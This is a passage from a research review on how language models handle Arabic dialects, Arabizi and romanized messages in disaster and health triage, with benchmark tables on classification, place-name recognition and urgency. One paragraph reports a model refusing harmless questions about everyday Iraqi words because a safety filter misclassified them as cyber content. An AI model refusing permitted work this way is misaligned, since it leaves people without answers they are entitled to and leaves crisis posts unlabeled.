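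Eida and colleagues changed only grammar, leaving out differences in vocabulary and spelling, which probably cause more trouble in real posts. As a control, they also replaced the same features with meaningless forms. On the same questions, Sa'idi grammar lowered Jais 2 8B's score by 3.9 points and the meaningless forms lowered it by 8.6. Some questions were evidently answerable without the altered words, so the test could measure only part of any difficulty those words caused.

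A small drop in the average score can also hide many changed answers. Nile-Chat 4B, a model built for Egyptian Arabic, scored 43.1% on one benchmark with Cairo grammar and 41.4% with a single Sa'idi feature. But of the questions it answered correctly in the Cairo version, it got 35% wrong in the Sa'idi version. In the other direction the figure was 32%, so most of the changes reflect instability rather than bias against Sa'idi. That instability would still be a problem for an agency if rewording one verb could move a post to another category.

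GPT-5's result is the most encouraging, because the dialogues resemble ordinary speech and its score was high in both versions. But the average dialogue had about 50 words over six turns, which gives a model far more context than a one-line request for help. Even with that context, the smaller models, which an agency could run on its own machines, lost several points.

Choosing a model built for Arabic does not reliably solve this. Among the small models that Al Kautsar and colleagues tested, several Arabic models did better than general models of similar size. But in the Iraqi test, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, both built for Arabic, scored about 10 points lower than Ministral 8B, a general model. The two Arabic models were at a disadvantage because they ran in a compressed format that can reduce accuracy.

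Naming the dialect in the prompt does not help either. When Altakrori and colleagues did so, average accuracy fell by about 2 points, and Gemma 3 12B lost 16.3 points on the Syrian questions. The models were also poor at identifying dialects, averaging 18.4% correct, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They could evidently answer many questions without being able to identify the dialect.

Writing dialect is harder for language models than reading it. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic, in which EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy but 36.4 for using the dialect. This matters less in triage because the software mainly has to read messages, and most people who write in dialect can understand a reply in MSA.

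In the Iraqi test, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, refused seven of 190 questions because a safety filter classified them as dangerous "cyber" content. The questions were about everyday Iraqi words, including *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"). The model refused the same seven in three runs, while the other 26 systems refused none. In triage, a refusal would leave a post without a label, so the software needs to send refused posts to a person.

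### Tests in Arabizi

Changing the script seems to hurt small models much more than changing the dialect. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Egyptian models, includes several tests in both scripts. One tests practical common sense with two possible answers per question, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Egyptian in Arabic script | Egyptian in Latin letters |
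|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0% | 52.9% |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 70.7% | 65.1% |

The first three models did little better than guessing when the text was in Latin letters. Yet in the exam test by Altakrori and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored only 1.1 points lower in Egyptian than in MSA, so it could process the dialect in Arabic script but not in Latin letters.

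Nile-Chat held up better because about a quarter of its training data was in Latin letters. Shang and colleagues used Claude both to produce much of that Latin-letter text from Arabic script and to prepare the tests. The spelling in the two may therefore have been unusually similar, and the gain may be smaller on real posts. The paper did not evaluate any large commercial models.

In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, Mahdi (2025) tested whether commercial models could classify 100 real Tunisian comments in Latin letters as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4o mini did best, at 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 58%. Always answering "positive" would have scored 37%. Mahdi was the only person who labeled the comments and did not repeat this test in Arabic script, so it is unclear how much the spelling affected the scores and how much the difficulty of the comments did.

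Mahdi also had the models convert the comments into Arabic script and counted the wrong, missing and extra characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 15 such errors per 100 characters. Qwen 3 made 316, which means it produced a lot of text that was not in the comments. Although Gemini converted the letters fairly well, it often misjudged what the writers meant, coming fifth of seven on sentiment with 46%.

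### Romanized messages to a health service

The best evidence on how spelling affects triage comes from India. For *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian nonprofit that answers WhatsApp questions from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers. From about 133,000 conversations they drew 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. In the service's two largest languages, most messages were in Latin letters: 83% of those in Hindi and 73% of those in Telugu.

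Human annotators labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. Eight models then did the same, using a fixed prompt with triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms. Every model had a lower weighted F1 on romanized messages than on those in native script. The five strongest models lost 1 to 8 points on average. The gaps were widest for Nepali, at up to 24 points for one model. Sarvam-M, a model optimized for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points overall.

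The next table shows how four of the strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3) sorted the messages in each group, on average.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
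| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Too vague | Too vague | 69.2% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Too vague | Emergency | 11.5% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| Too vague | Non-emergency | 19.2% | 20.5% | 22.6% |

The models found nearly the same share of emergencies in native script (66.8%) as in romanized text (65.4%), and they missed about a third even in English. Most of the gap between scripts came from routine questions, which the models sorted correctly 83.4% of the time in native script and 67.4% when romanized. The last three rows are less reliable because only about 75 of the messages were truly too vague.

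With romanized messages, the models dismissed fewer emergencies as routine but marked more of them as too vague. Marking an emergency as vague is safer than marking it as routine if a nurse quickly follows up on every vague message, but it makes little difference to the patient if vague messages wait at the back of the queue. The queue would also be longer, because a third of routine romanized messages would be marked as vague or urgent, compared with a sixth of those in native script.

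Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one organization. They multiplied the 41 million people it has reached by the 56% they assumed would write in romanized text, then by an average loss of 8.6%. The estimate also assumes that each person sends one message and that a model sorts it, but the study tested the models only on past messages, and none was used to sort messages for real patients. Most of the extra errors would concern routine questions.

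People who write in Latin letters might also describe different problems, or describe them less clearly. To rule this out, the team had GPT-4o translate 453 medical prompts from an existing benchmark into both scripts for all six languages. With the same medical content, weighted F1 was still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions, so spelling alone can lower accuracy.

The models often seemed to understand the messages they got wrong. In one example, a woman asked in romanized Hindi what she should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry but labeled it too vague, although it had labeled a similar request in English as a non-emergency. GPT-5.1 reviewed another model's reasoning to judge whether that model had understood each message. In 73% of the errors on real romanized Hindi messages, it judged the model's understanding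 adequate. In Telugu and Kannada, for which the model probably had less training text, most errors began with a failure to understand the message. These shares are rough because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached an answer.

### Converting the script

If Latin letters are the problem, software could convert a message into its native script before sorting it. Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o for this conversion and also tried translating the romanized messages into English. The table shows weighted F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

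| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Originally in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |

Conversion nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-80B and more than closed it for GPT-4o. It also worked slightly better than translation, perhaps because it keeps the writer's own words.

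However, weighted F1 can rise while a system misses more emergencies. A different version of the method used a single prompt to have GPT-4o convert each message, reason about it and then label it. Weighted F1 on romanized messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but recall on emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The team avoided this drop by using the prompt only for messages that the model had first called too vague. For the simpler conversion in the table, the team reports only weighted F1, so an agency would need to check recall on emergencies before relying on it.

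Applying these results to Arabizi is an inference, since the study included no Arabic and neither Arabizi study involved emergencies. People improvise the spelling in both kinds of writing, and models have seen far less of either than of the native script. The gap could be larger in Arabizi because digits replace some letters and the spelling varies by country.

Converting messages into native script is also riskier for Arabic than for Hindi. Hindi script shows most vowels, so little is lost. Arabic script usually omits short vowels, so converting Arabizi into it would erase the difference between *anqizuna* and *anqazuna*. A system that converts Arabizi should therefore give the model the original post as well.

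## Recognizing what an Arabic crisis post reports, and where

The third premise is that triage tools inherit the weaknesses of the language models they run on. Tests on real Arabic disaster tweets provide a fairly direct check for two steps of triage, sorting tweets by content and finding the places they name. Most of these tests date from 2021 to 2024 and used models with well under a billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026, but they are more useful for showing where the errors come from. In several of them, switching to a different disaster seems to have reduced accuracy at least as much as switching to a different language.

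### Labeled tweets in English and Arabic

English has far more labeled crisis data than Arabic. CrisisBench, which Alam and other members of the HumAID team assembled from earlier datasets in 2021, has about 166,100 tweets labeled as informative or not and 141,500 labeled by humanitarian category. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) merged seven public datasets into a similar pool of 164,625 tweets, 84% of them in English. Its list of ten languages includes Dutch, with only 101 tweets, but not Arabic.

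The main Arabic collection is much smaller if we count only labeled tweets. *Kawārith* (Arabic for "crises"; Alharbi and Lee, 2021) contains 1,658,795 tweets about 22 crises between 2018 and 2020. Nearly half the tweets concern COVID-19, and most of the collection consists of retweets or other copies, which leaves about 429,000 different texts. Volunteers labeled 12,446 tweets from seven of the crises, but they marked the 2,005 COVID-19 tweets among them only as relevant or irrelevant. The remaining 10,441 have content labels, about a fourteenth as many as in CrisisBench. Among the other Arabic datasets, one has about 9,000 Saudi tweets on floods, dust storms and traffic accidents, but its labels cover only the type of event and when it happened.

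The post from the woman on University Street would probably not appear in Kawārith. Alharbi and Lee preferred missing relevant tweets to collecting irrelevant ones, so they searched mainly for hashtags and phrases tied to a particular event and often avoided general terms such as "heavy rain". Her post has no hashtag and does not name the flood. They also kept only tweets that Twitter had tagged as Arabic. They suggest this is one reason they found so few about the Lebanese floods of December 2019, since people in Lebanon also tweet in Arabizi and English. Before labeling, they dropped tweets of fewer than four words as too short to be meaningful, which would have excluded a post consisting of أنقذونا ("rescue us") and a two-word street name.

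The table shows the six content labels, with examples paraphrased from the paper. A few tweets have more than one label.

| Label | Example | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and criticism | Resignations are not enough, and negligent officials should face trial | 2,748 |
| Caution, preparations and other updates | Forecasters expect rain and sandstorms, and schools will close on Thursday | 2,359 |
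| Emotional support and prayers | A prayer for Egypt and its people | 2,346 |
| Irrelevant | A poetic line about storms inside us that no forecast can detect | 1,646 |
| Affected individuals and help | Ten Beirut firefighters are missing | 1,222 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | Bad weather has cut off water in Cairo | 596 |

In Kawārith, the label that matters most to rescuers, "affected individuals and help", covers missing people, appeals for blood, donations and volunteering. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on Kawārith without being able to tell someone who needs rescue from someone offering supplies. HumAID divides these posts into several classes, and GPT-4o often confused two of them, requests and relief efforts.

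Kawārith also contains less dialect than its description as a "multi-dialect" collection suggests. In *IDRISI-RA*, Suwaileh, Imran and Elsayed (2023) ran a dialect classifier on 4,593 of Kawārith's relevant tweets, and it labeled 86.8% as MSA. Most of the rest were in Egyptian or Gulf Arabic. Lebanese made up 3.8% of the dialect tweets, or about 23 posts. These shares are rough because dialect classifiers make many mistakes on short texts, but a model trained on Kawārith clearly learns from few posts written the way the woman writes.

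### Familiar disasters and new ones

For each of the seven crises, Alharbi and Lee trained a separate classifier on 80% of that crisis's labeled tweets and tested it on the rest. All the classifiers started from AraBERT, a small language model trained on Arabic text. The table gives the better result of two training settings.

| Crisis | Labeled tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (relevant or irrelevant only) | 2,005 | 0.83 |
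| Kuwait floods, 2018 | 4,100 | 0.80 |
| Hafr al-Batin floods, Saudi Arabia, 2019 | 1,615 | 0.80 |
| "Dragon" storms, Egypt, 2020 | 1,010 | 0.79 |
| Jordan floods, 2018 | 2,000 | 0.76 |
| Beirut explosion, 2020 | 1,010 | 0.73 |
| Cairo bombing, 2019 | 706 | 0.70 |

These scores are respectable for so little training data, but scores on the smaller sets are unstable. The Cairo score fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the team changed only the batch size, the number of tweets the model trains on before each update. Only 17 Cairo tweets reported damage to infrastructure, so the test set had three or four, and one mistake could noticeably change the average.

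Agencies rarely have labeled tweets from the disaster they are responding to, at least in the first days. To recreate that situation, Alharbi and Lee (2022), in *Classifying Arabic Crisis Tweets using Data Selection and Pre-trained Language Models*, trained on six of the crises and tested on the seventh. They compared training on all the old tweets with training only on those most similar to the new ones. A language model first turns each tweet into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two tweets is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

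similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For each unlabeled tweet from the new crisis, the software picked the ten most similar relevant tweets from the old crises. The classifier then trained on these and on the old irrelevant tweets. This selection raised macro F1 for separating relevant from irrelevant tweets by an average of 4.6 points (a point here is 0.01), and by 9.9 points for the Kuwait floods. The classifier did better with fewer examples, so some of the old tweets must have made it less accurate on a new disaster, even though all the tweets were in Arabic.

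**Automatic labels.** A classifier trained on old crises can also label tweets from the new disaster. In self-training, it keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains again with those included. Alharbi and Lee required 99% confidence and repeated the process twice. Weighted F1 rose by 12.2 points for COVID-19, which had little in common with floods and explosions. But the average gain was only 1.8 points, and the method made results worse for the Hafr al-Batin floods, where the classifier mislabeled many irrelevant tweets and then trained on those errors.

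Researchers have also tried distant supervision on Arabic tweets. The software collects words typical of past disasters and uses new tweets containing related words as training examples, so nobody has to label tweets during the emergency. But a post like the woman's, which describes a flood without any of the usual words, is unlikely to become an example.

### Training in English and sorting in Arabic

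The large stock of English labels suggests another solution. In cross-lingual transfer, developers train a classifier on examples in one language and use it in another. It works in four steps:

1. A multilingual model learns from unlabeled text in many languages. XLM-RoBERTa, a common choice, learned by predicting hidden words in web text in 100 languages.
2. The model turns each post into a vector, h. Posts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even if they are in different languages.
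3. Developers add a small layer that converts the vector into a probability for each category, and train it and the model on labeled English posts: probabilities = softmax(W × h + b). The training sets the numbers in W and b, and softmax makes the results add up to 1.
4. The classifier then sorts Arabic posts, although it has never seen a labeled one.

The last step works only if an Arabic post about a flood gets a vector close to those of English posts about floods. If the model represents the Lebanese word for water poorly, the post's vector may not be close to theirs. Developers can work around this with machine translation, either by translating incoming Arabic posts into English or by translating the labeled English posts into Arabic and training on the translations.

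In *Cross-lingual Classification of Crisis-related Tweets Using Machine Translation*, Al Amer, Lee and Smith (2023) tried all three approaches with XLM-RoBERTa. Their English tweets came from a 2016 CrisisNLP collection and their Arabic ones from Kawārith. The two datasets had different content labels, so they labelled tweets by type of disaster instead, as storm (including floods), epidemic or irrelevant. In *Adopting Ensemble Learning for Cross-lingual Classification of Crisis-related Text On Social Media* (2024), they combined the English tweets with their Arabic translations, split them into three parts, trained a classifier on each and took a majority vote.

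| Training tweets | Test tweets | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.96 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.91 |
| English | Arabic | 0.53 |
| English | Arabic, translated into English | 0.61 |
| English, translated into Arabic | Arabic | 0.72 |
| English and its Arabic translation, with a vote (2024) | Arabic | 0.78 |

With Arabic labels, the classifier did only 5 points worse than the English one, although it had about 5,000 tweets in all and the English one had 17,000. With English labels alone, it lost 38 points. Translating the training tweets recovered half of that loss, and adding the vote raised this to about two thirds.

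An F1 of 0.78 is still a modest result on an easy task. The classifier only had to label each post as about a storm, an epidemic, or neither, which would not help anyone decide where to send help. It also often labeled irrelevant posts as storm posts, so its macro F1 was 0.70.

### A new language or a new disaster

The fall from 0.96 to 0.53 can't be attributed to the switch to Arabic alone, because the disasters changed too. The epidemics in the English data were Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome, while the Arabic data covered COVID-19. The English storms included a cyclone in the Pacific and a hurricane in Mexico, while the Arabic ones were mostly floods in desert countries.

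In the 2023 study, Al Amer and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps to separate the two. They had a person translate 500 of the Arabic tweets into English and compared the results with machine translations of the same tweets. The machine translations contained some serious errors. The Arabic word for floods, سيول, is also the Arabic spelling of Seoul, and the software translated it as "Seoul" whenever the name of a country or city stood next to it, as one usually does in tweets about floods. Human translation fixed such errors, but weighted F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.47. A classifier trained on Arabic tweets scored 0.94 on the same 500 tweets.

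Even when the posts were in good English, a classifier that scored 0.96 on familiar English disasters got fewer than half of the posts right. Much of that loss probably came from the different disasters and from differences in what the two sets of labelers counted as irrelevant. Translation quality explains little of it, and dialect does not seem to explain it either, because rewriting the tweets in MSA raised the score by just 2 points.

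The classifier trained on English scored lower on the 500 tweets than on the full set. Al Amer and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a likelier reason is that they had balanced the categories only in the full set. A small sample makes a score less reliable but does not lower it.

The 2024 study also supports this interpretation. A classifier trained and tested on the English tweets scored 0.96, and one trained and tested on machine translations of those tweets into Arabic scored 0.94. Since the disasters were the same, changing the language lowered the score by about 2 points. Machine-translated Arabic is more uniform than what people write, so the true effect of language is probably larger. But it would have to be many times larger to explain the fall to between 0.7 and 0.8 on real Arabic tweets.

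Sánchez and colleagues designed their study to separate the two effects, though not for Arabic. They never used the same event for training and testing, and they varied the language and the type of disaster independently. The classifiers only labeled tweets as related to a crisis or not. The table gives the average F1 on Spanish and Italian tweets for two methods, XLM-RoBERTa and translation into English followed by an English model.

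| Training data | XLM-RoBERTa | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Same language, other types of disaster | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| English, same type of disaster | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English, other types of disaster | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| English, all types | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| English and the test language, all types | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Training on English tweets worked at least as well as training on tweets in the test language, mainly because there were far more English tweets. For Spanish earthquakes, for example, the classifier could learn from 150 Spanish tweets about other types of disaster or 35,720 English ones. The type of disaster hardly mattered, probably because the question was so general. Words for death, damage and rescue are enough to suggest a crisis of some kind, but not to tell a storm from an epidemic.

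These results may overstate how well the models would work on Arabic. Spanish and Italian share an alphabet and many words with English, and the models had been trained on a lot of text in both. The test may also have been somewhat artificial, since the team filled gaps in the unrelated category with tweets translated from English.

### Requests for help in three languages

The task closest to triage is deciding whether a message asks for something an emergency service can provide. *Multilingual Serviceability Model for Detecting and Ranking Help Requests on Social Media* (Vitiugin and Purohit, 2024) presents MulTMR, a system for finding such messages in English, Spanish and Turkish. It trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs and internal values of three "teacher" models, a method called knowledge distillation. One teacher was trained to find requests, another to classify questions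 and a third to detect sarcasm. Vitiugin and Purohit included the last two because an earlier version had mistaken sarcastic questions for requests and missed very short questions.

The system scored well when it trained on all three languages and less well when the test language was missing from the training data. The last column gives the accuracy of a program that always chose the more common answer.

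| Training languages | Test language | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 0.89 | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| English and Spanish | Turkish | 0.74 | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| English and Turkish | Spanish | 0.80 | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| Spanish and Turkish | English | 0.80 | 81.1% | 81.3% |

Without labeled English examples, the system was no more accurate than a program that rejected every message. Poor general ability in English can't be the reason, because XLM-RoBERTa, the model behind these scores, learned from more text in English than in Turkish. Removing a language from the training data also removed all the disasters covered in that language, and people's messages differed from one disaster to another. All the Turkish messages came from the 2023 earthquake, and 58% of them were requests, compared with 19% of the English ones. Many Turkish messages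 gave little more than an address, while the Spanish messages often included complaints about the service.

MulTMR also ranks messages. Vitiugin and Purohit scored the rankings with a measure called nDCG, which gives each real request a value that depends on its position in the list:

value = 1 / log₂(1 + position)

A request ranked first is worth 1, and one ranked third is worth 0.5. The program adds up these values and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking. On average, the system scored 0.99 for the top five messages and 0.94 for the top 20. These scores are excellent, but they don't show how well the system ranks messages further down the list, which an analyst who can read 200 posts also needs to know.

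### Why scores from different datasets mislead

Macro F1 scores on Kawārith range from 0.70 to 0.83, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for recent systems on HumAID's English tweets. Kawārith's scores are probably higher because it has about half as many categories and each of its classifiers had to learn only one disaster, not because Arabic tweets are easier to sort.

Researchers sometimes make this mistake too. In 2023, Al Amer and colleagues compared their 0.72 for Arabic with another team's 0.52 for Italian and concluded that they had surpassed results for languages closer to English, but the other team had used different categories and different tweets. The 2-point difference between the 0.78 for Arabic and the 0.80 for Spanish and Italian doesn't measure a language gap either, because the first score is for naming the type of disaster and the second is for recognizing that there was one.

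The experiment with the 500 translated tweets avoided this problem by keeping the posts and labels the same, but hardly anyone else has done this for Arabic crisis posts.

### Finding the place

After sorting a post, the software has to find any place names in it. Capital letters help with this in English, but Arabic has none, and many Arabic place names are also ordinary words. Al-Bayda (البيضاء), a city in Libya, means "the white", and the same word appears in السيارة البيضاء, "the white car". Software can also mistake the word for floods (سيول) for Seoul, which is spelled the same way.

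Short prepositions attach to the name that follows. "In Beirut" is the single word ببيروت, so a search for the whole word بيروت ("Beirut") would miss it. Removing every initial ب doesn't solve the problem, because Beirut itself begins with that letter and would become يروت, which is not a place.

Most systems treat location mention recognition as a labeling task, in which the model gives each word a tag. Suwaileh and colleagues used five tags: B for the first word of a place name, I for a word inside it, L for the last word, U for a name of one word and O for everything else. Part of the woman's post would look like this:

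| Word | Meaning | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| الأول | "first" | O |
| بشارع | "on" + "street" | B |
| الجامعة | "the university" | L |
| معنا | "with us" | O |

If the model tagged الجامعة as U and بشارع as O, rescuers would go to the university. In a harder version of the task, the model also has to assign each place one of nine types, such as city, neighborhood or street.

Suwaileh and colleagues built IDRISI-RA from the labeled part of Kawārith. They could still download only 4,593 of its 6,182 relevant tweets. Seven volunteers, chosen because they knew the country concerned, marked 5,236 mentions of places. They agreed well on which words were place names (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on the type of place (0.67). For example, Hafr al-Batin is both a city and a province, and the volunteers differed on which to call it.

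The team compared two general tools for finding Arabic names with two models trained on IDRISI-RA. They divided each crisis's tweets at random in one test, and in the other they trained on earlier tweets and tested on later ones, which is closer to real use. The table gives the average F1 over the seven crises, without types.

| Model | Random split | Earlier to later tweets |
|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT-Mix (general) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
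| Farasa (general) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Simpler statistical model, trained on IDRISI-RA | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| MARBERT, trained on IDRISI-RA | 0.91 | 0.85 |

All four tools were made for Arabic, so language explains little of the large difference between them. The two general tools were trained mainly on other kinds of text, such as news, and never on labeled disaster tweets. An agency that used one of the general tools without checking would have missed many places.

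The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The Cairo bombing set has 623 mentions but only 24 different places, so a model that memorized a short list would do nearly as well as MARBERT's 0.99. For the Beirut explosion, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.58 when the test used later tweets, perhaps because people had started to mention other places. Three quarters of all mentions are of large areas, such as countries and cities. Alharbi and Lee collected tweets by searching for hashtags that often named the affected area, so a model gets credit for finding "Kuwait" in a tweet about the Kuwait floods. Rescuers already know which country they are in and need to know the street, but the dataset has few streets.

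Models also score much lower here on disasters they weren't trained on. On flood tweets, MARBERT scored 0.93 after training on floods, 0.69 after training on COVID-19, 0.60 after bombings and 0.50 after storms. The storm set had only 217 training tweets, which explains part of the 0.50. On the Beirut tweets, models trained on data from one other country scored between 0.52 and 0.66. Models trained on six crises and tested on the seventh averaged 0.76 across all seven. Adding the seventh crisis's own tweets to the training data barely changed that average, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.91 for models trained only on the crisis they were tested on.

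IDRISI-RE, an English counterpart by the same researchers, also came out in 2023. Comparing scores on the two would not measure a language gap either, because the tweets and the places they mention are different.

After recognizing a place name, the software still has to work out which place it refers to. Many Arab cities could have a University Street, and there is a Tripoli in both Lebanon and Libya. IDRISI-RA does not yet cover this step. Suwaileh and colleagues also used their best model to mark places in another 1.2 million tweets, but those automatic labels contain the model's errors, so they are more useful for training than for testing.

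### What large language models might change

A prompted LLM avoids some of these problems because it has not been fine-tuned on old disasters and so can't learn misleading patterns that way. GPT-5's strong results on everyday dialogues in 13 dialects suggest that a leading model would interpret most Arabic crisis posts correctly. But researchers seem to have published little or nothing on how well LLMs from 2025 or 2026 classify Arabic disaster tweets or identify the places they mention.

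*Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) tests whether models can assign a tweet to one of HumAID's ten content categories, given the original instructions for human labelers. Kawārith's labels are too broad for the same test in Arabic, and there is no obvious replacement. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) reviews the few crisis datasets in languages other than English, and Kawārith is the only Arabic one it mentions.

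The closest recent evidence is *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), in which a 70-billion-parameter model built for Arabic found none of the high-risk calls in the test set when given only instructions. After fine-tuning on labeled calls, its macro F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.81. Phone calls about suicide differ greatly from tweets about floods, and the percentages suggest that the test included only about 18 high-risk calls. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large model built for Arabic will recognize an emergency without labeled examples.

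Researchers could run a useful first test with fairly little work by dividing the 1,222 Kawārith tweets about affected people and help into requests, offers and reports, and having people translate them into English. Any difference between a model's scores on the Arabic and English versions would be due to language or translation, because the disasters and labels would be the same. Kawārith has been public since 2021, so current models may have been trained on its tweets, and the test would also need some newer posts.

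## Judging urgency across languages, directly or through translation

Once a system has identified what a post reports and where, it has to estimate how soon someone must act. That estimate sets the post's place in the queue. The third premise, that triage tools inherit the weaknesses of language models, is harder to test for urgency than for categories and places, because the main recent study used a very small model and some of its published figures appear to be wrong.

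Urgency is how quickly harm will occur or get worse if nobody acts. It differs from severity (how bad the harm is), relevance (whether the post concerns the disaster at all) and emotional tone (how upset the writer sounds). A report that a building collapsed yesterday and killed everyone inside describes severe harm, but rescuers can no longer change the outcome. A prayer for the dead may express strong emotion but contain no request for help.

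The hard case is a calmly worded plea. Suppose a man in a flooded Lebanese town posts:

معنا مريض سكري والأنسولين خلص

One man's post translates as "We have a diabetic with us and the insulin has run out." He does not write "urgent" or "help", and his wording is not alarmed. A reader recognizes the danger only by knowing what can happen to a diabetic without insulin. Software that relies on alarmed wording would rank his post below an angry complaint about a late evacuation order.

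People can underrate such posts too. For *Detecting Urgency Status of Crisis Tweets*, Sarioglu Kayi, Nan and colleagues (2020) had online workers sort 1,919 English disaster tweets into four levels of urgency. The table paraphrases their examples and shows how much the workers agreed.

| Level | Example | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | My uncle is trapped in Kathmandu with diabetes and a chest infection | 134 | 69.9% |
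| Definitely urgent | Help us find a friend's parents, last heard from on the way to Everest base camp | 378 | 72.6% |
| Somewhat urgent | A hospital has run out of medical supplies | 589 | 53.7% |
| Not urgent | Prayers for those affected | 818 | 78.0% |

The tweet about the hospital without supplies is brief and factual, and workers agreed least about tweets at its urgency level. To train a classifier, the team merged the two lower levels into "not urgent", which gave this tweet the same label as a prayer. The team also noticed that workers had marked some general updates as urgent, partly because people tend to do so even after the emergency has passed.

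### An early test in Sinhala and Odia

Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues used cross-lingual transfer from English tweets to find urgent messages in Sinhala, spoken mainly in Sri Lanka, and Odia, spoken in the Indian state of Odisha, without labeled training examples in either language. Their final system combined several classifiers and flagged a text if any one of them did, which catches more urgent messages but also raises more false alarms.

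The system's macro F1 was 76.5% in English, 63.5% in Sinhala and 62.6% in Odia, while random labels would score about 50%. It seems to work equally well in Sinhala and Odia, although the test sets were so small that one can work out the number of texts behind the published averages from the averages themselves. The English row is approximate because it assumes that the test tweets had the same share of urgent cases as the whole collection.

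| Test language | Macro F1 | Urgent texts | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.5% | about 100 | about 60 | just under 30 |
| Sinhala | 63.5% | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| Odia | 62.6% | 82 | 20 | 16 |

The system found half of the urgent texts in Sinhala but only a quarter in Odia. Macro F1 obscures this difference because half of the score depends on the non-urgent texts, which are easy to classify correctly. One of the individual classifiers had a macro precision of 96.4% in Sinhala even though it missed 13 of the 14 urgent sentences, because the only sentence it flagged was urgent.

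The tests differed in more than language. The English test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, while the Sinhala and Odia texts came from packages of material ranging from formal news to social media. Native speakers had labeled those texts as urgent or not urgent, without using the four levels. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were much weaker than current ones.

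### One hundred scenarios in 30 languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested urgency more directly by keeping the scenarios the same and changing the language. They had ChatGPT write short English descriptions of natural disasters at six levels of urgency, from Not Urgent to Critical, and picked 100 by hand. They translated these into 29 other languages with a small version of NLLB-200, an open-weight translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. Llama 3.2 then rated the urgency of every version. The whole prompt, including one example of each level, was in the same language as the scenario.

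| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Chinese | Marathi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Medium | Low | Not Urgent |
| Tornado in the city center, rescuers needed | Critical | Low | Medium | Medium | Critical | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising fast, shelters and transport needed | Medium | High | Low | High | Critical | Not Urgent |
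| Strong winds, minor damage possible | High | Critical | Low | Not Urgent | Medium | No rating |

These four are among the worst cases because the researchers chose the scenarios whose ratings varied most. The model also often failed to give any rating, producing a valid label for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages, counting English.

The English ratings are also an unreliable standard. Llama rated possible minor wind damage as High, but rated fast-rising rivers, where older and disabled people needed to be moved, as Medium. A different rating in another language is therefore not always a worse one.

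The version of Llama 3.2 in the study has only 1 billion parameters and officially supports eight languages, of which only English and Spanish are in the table. The study also tested the model's translations into English, which gives some idea of how well it could process each language. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 42 from Spanish, 35 from Indonesian, 13 from Chinese and from Marathi, and 1.4 from Amharic. The model could not judge the urgency of Amharic sentences without processing their meaning, so "Not Urgent" was probably just its usual answer. Its ratings could also be inconsistent between supported languages. The conference version by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, presented in June 2026 as work in progress, describes a flood evacuation order that the model rated High in English and Not Urgent in Hindi, which it officially supports.

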